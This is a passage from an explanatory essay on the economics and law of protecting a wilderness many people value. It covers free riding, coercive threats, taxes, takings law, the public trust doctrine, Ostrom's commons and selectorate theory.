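Forethought describes a way to free ride even then. Someone who expects such a contract could change her own preferences so that she no longer cares about the region. The organiser would leave her out because she would refuse to pay, and the others would save the region she originally wanted to save. If everyone did this, nobody would be left to pay. The organiser could promise in advance to include everyone who had ever cared, but people would then have a reason to change their preferences before he made the promise.

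This is speculative, and people who love a place might refuse to stop loving it just to save $100. But Forethought also supports its conclusion with a 2010 proof by Saijo and Yamato that some kinds of one-round voluntary scheme can't guarantee that everyone contributes. Schemes with several rounds might work better, because people could see who had paid in earlier rounds, but Forethought has spent less time on those and for now prefers taxes.

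Even if AI got every person to pay the full $200 for the original region, the owner would turn down the $20 billion.

### Owners who threaten what others value

An owner can profit from other people's preferences even if she has no use for the land. Suppose mining the region would lose her $1 billion, but she could convince the public that she would do it anyway. If people could act together, they would pay her up to $20 billion not to mine.

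*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) discusses two problems with deals between people who have different moral views. First, someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Second, buyers need to know what the seller would have done without a deal. Suppose the public would pay up to $20 billion to stop a landowner who was certain to mine a region. If there was only a 10% chance that she would mine it, the public should offer at most $2 billion. Ord doesn't expect these problems to make such trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers that made things worse.

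England and Wales had a similar problem after 1981, when a new law let landowners claim compensation for profits they gave up by not damaging protected wildlife sites. Some claimed for draining or ploughing that they might never have done. A law passed in 2000 let conservation agencies refuse permission for such work without paying for lost profits.

Moorhouse and MacAskill worry more about threats to create something terrible. In their example, Alice doesn't care about animals and threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her some of his resources. If people used 1% of all resources to carry out such threats, and the resulting harms counted 100 times as much as equally large benefits, the harm would outweigh everything good that came from the other 99%. Most legal systems forbid threats of violence and other crimes but allow some threats that cause distress.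 Moorhouse and MacAskill think it might be very hard to write a law that forbids all the dangerous ones.

Changing who holds the right would stop the owner of the wild region from threatening to mine it, as long as the state could enforce the change. The 100 million people also have some protection because it is hard to raise money from them, and there is little point in threatening a group that can't pay. A government that can tax them is a more attractive target.

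### Taxes, bans and public trusts

A government can overcome free riding by making everyone pay. A tax of $90 a person would raise the $9 billion needed to buy the region. But a vote on the tax would count the people who want the region without measuring how much they value it. If 51 million people valued it at $95 each and the other 49 million at nothing, the tax would pass, although the region would be worth less than $5 billion in total. If 49 million people valued it at $1,000 each and the rest at nothing, the tax would fail, although the region would be worth $49 billion. Forethought adds that a minority may have to pay for goods it doesn't care about while the goods it values get no funding.

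Buying the $50 billion region would take $500 from each person, more than any of them can pay. The government could instead ban mining, which would in effect give the right to the public, but it might still have to pay the owner. David Lucas bought two beachfront lots for $975,000 before South Carolina banned building on them. In his case, the US Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that a state must pay compensation when its rules remove all economically beneficial use of land, unless older principles of property law already prohibited that use.

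One such principle is the public trust doctrine, under which a state holds certain resources, mainly shorelines and navigable waters, on behalf of the public and can't simply give them away. In 1869 Illinois granted a railway company more than 1,000 acres of the bed of Lake Michigan along Chicago's waterfront. The state repealed the grant four years later, and in 1892 the Supreme Court ruled that it could take the land back. In 1983 California's highest court applied the doctrine to streams that Los Angeles had been diverting from Mono Lake for decades, and the state later limited how much water the city could take.

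The public trust doctrine works best for resources that the public held from the start. Extending it to land that has been in private hands for generations would bring demands for compensation. Asteroids and distant stars have no owners yet, so governments could put them into a public trust much more cheaply.

New York protects its state-owned forests in the Adirondack and Catskill mountains through its constitution, which has required them to stay wild since the 1890s. Any exception must be approved by two successive legislatures and then by a majority of voters. Voters have approved a number of exceptions, most of them small, and the forests are still there. But the state already owned this land, so it didn't have to buy out a mining company first.

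### Commons that their users govern

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes a well-run commons in the Swiss village of Törbel, where farmers have shared mountain pastures for more than 500 years. Under a rule from 1517, no farmer may send more cows up the mountain in summer than he can feed through the winter. A local official can fine anyone who breaks the rule.

Ostrom found that lasting arrangements of this kind tend to have clear boundaries, rules that the users helped to write, monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that start small. These conditions suit a few hundred farmers who need the same pasture and can see how many cows each of them grazes. The 100 million people who care about the wild region can't watch it or each other, and their daily lives won't change if someone ruins it. Ostrom thought larger systems could work by combining local groups into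 regional ones, but the people living near the wild region might prefer the income from a mine.

### Leaders who need many supporters

Goldstein and Salib think democracies have a built-in reason to supply public goods. They rely on selectorate theory, which assumes that leaders do whatever keeps enough supporters to stay in power. Whether a leader would preserve the wild region then depends on how many supporters she needs. Suppose she could sell it to a mining company for $50 billion and divide the money among them. If she needs only 1,000 generals and officials, each gets $50 million and is happy to give up the region. If she needs 50 million voters, each gets $1,000, half of what they would accept for losing it, so she does better by leaving it wild.

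By the same reasoning, she has no incentive to protect something her supporters don't want. If the 50 million people she needs don't care about the region, she can sell it and ignore the 50 million who do. The theory also assumes that leaders will still need voters, which Kulveit and others doubt.

In August 2023, about 59% of Ecuador's voters chose to stop oil production in the part of Yasuní that foreign donors hadn't paid to protect. The state oil company had been pumping there since 2016. The country's constitutional court had given the government a year to shut down the wells if the vote passed, but by the deadline the government had closed only a few of more than 200.

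Majorities can also use their power against minorities. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a majority might ban things that only a minority values highly, and give psychedelic drugs as a present-day example. Protecting a wilderness that many people love can do even more harm to the people who live in it. Native Americans lived and hunted in Yellowstone when Congress made it a national park in 1872, and within about a decade the authorities had driven them out.

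Goldstein and Salib expect individual rights to keep majorities from overriding minorities, but much depends on the kind of right. If the law lets the government take a family's home in the wild region for compensation set by a court, the majority can remove the family. If the government needs the family's consent, the family can stay. But if every owner in the region has the same protection, the owner who wants to dig a mine can also refuse to sell.
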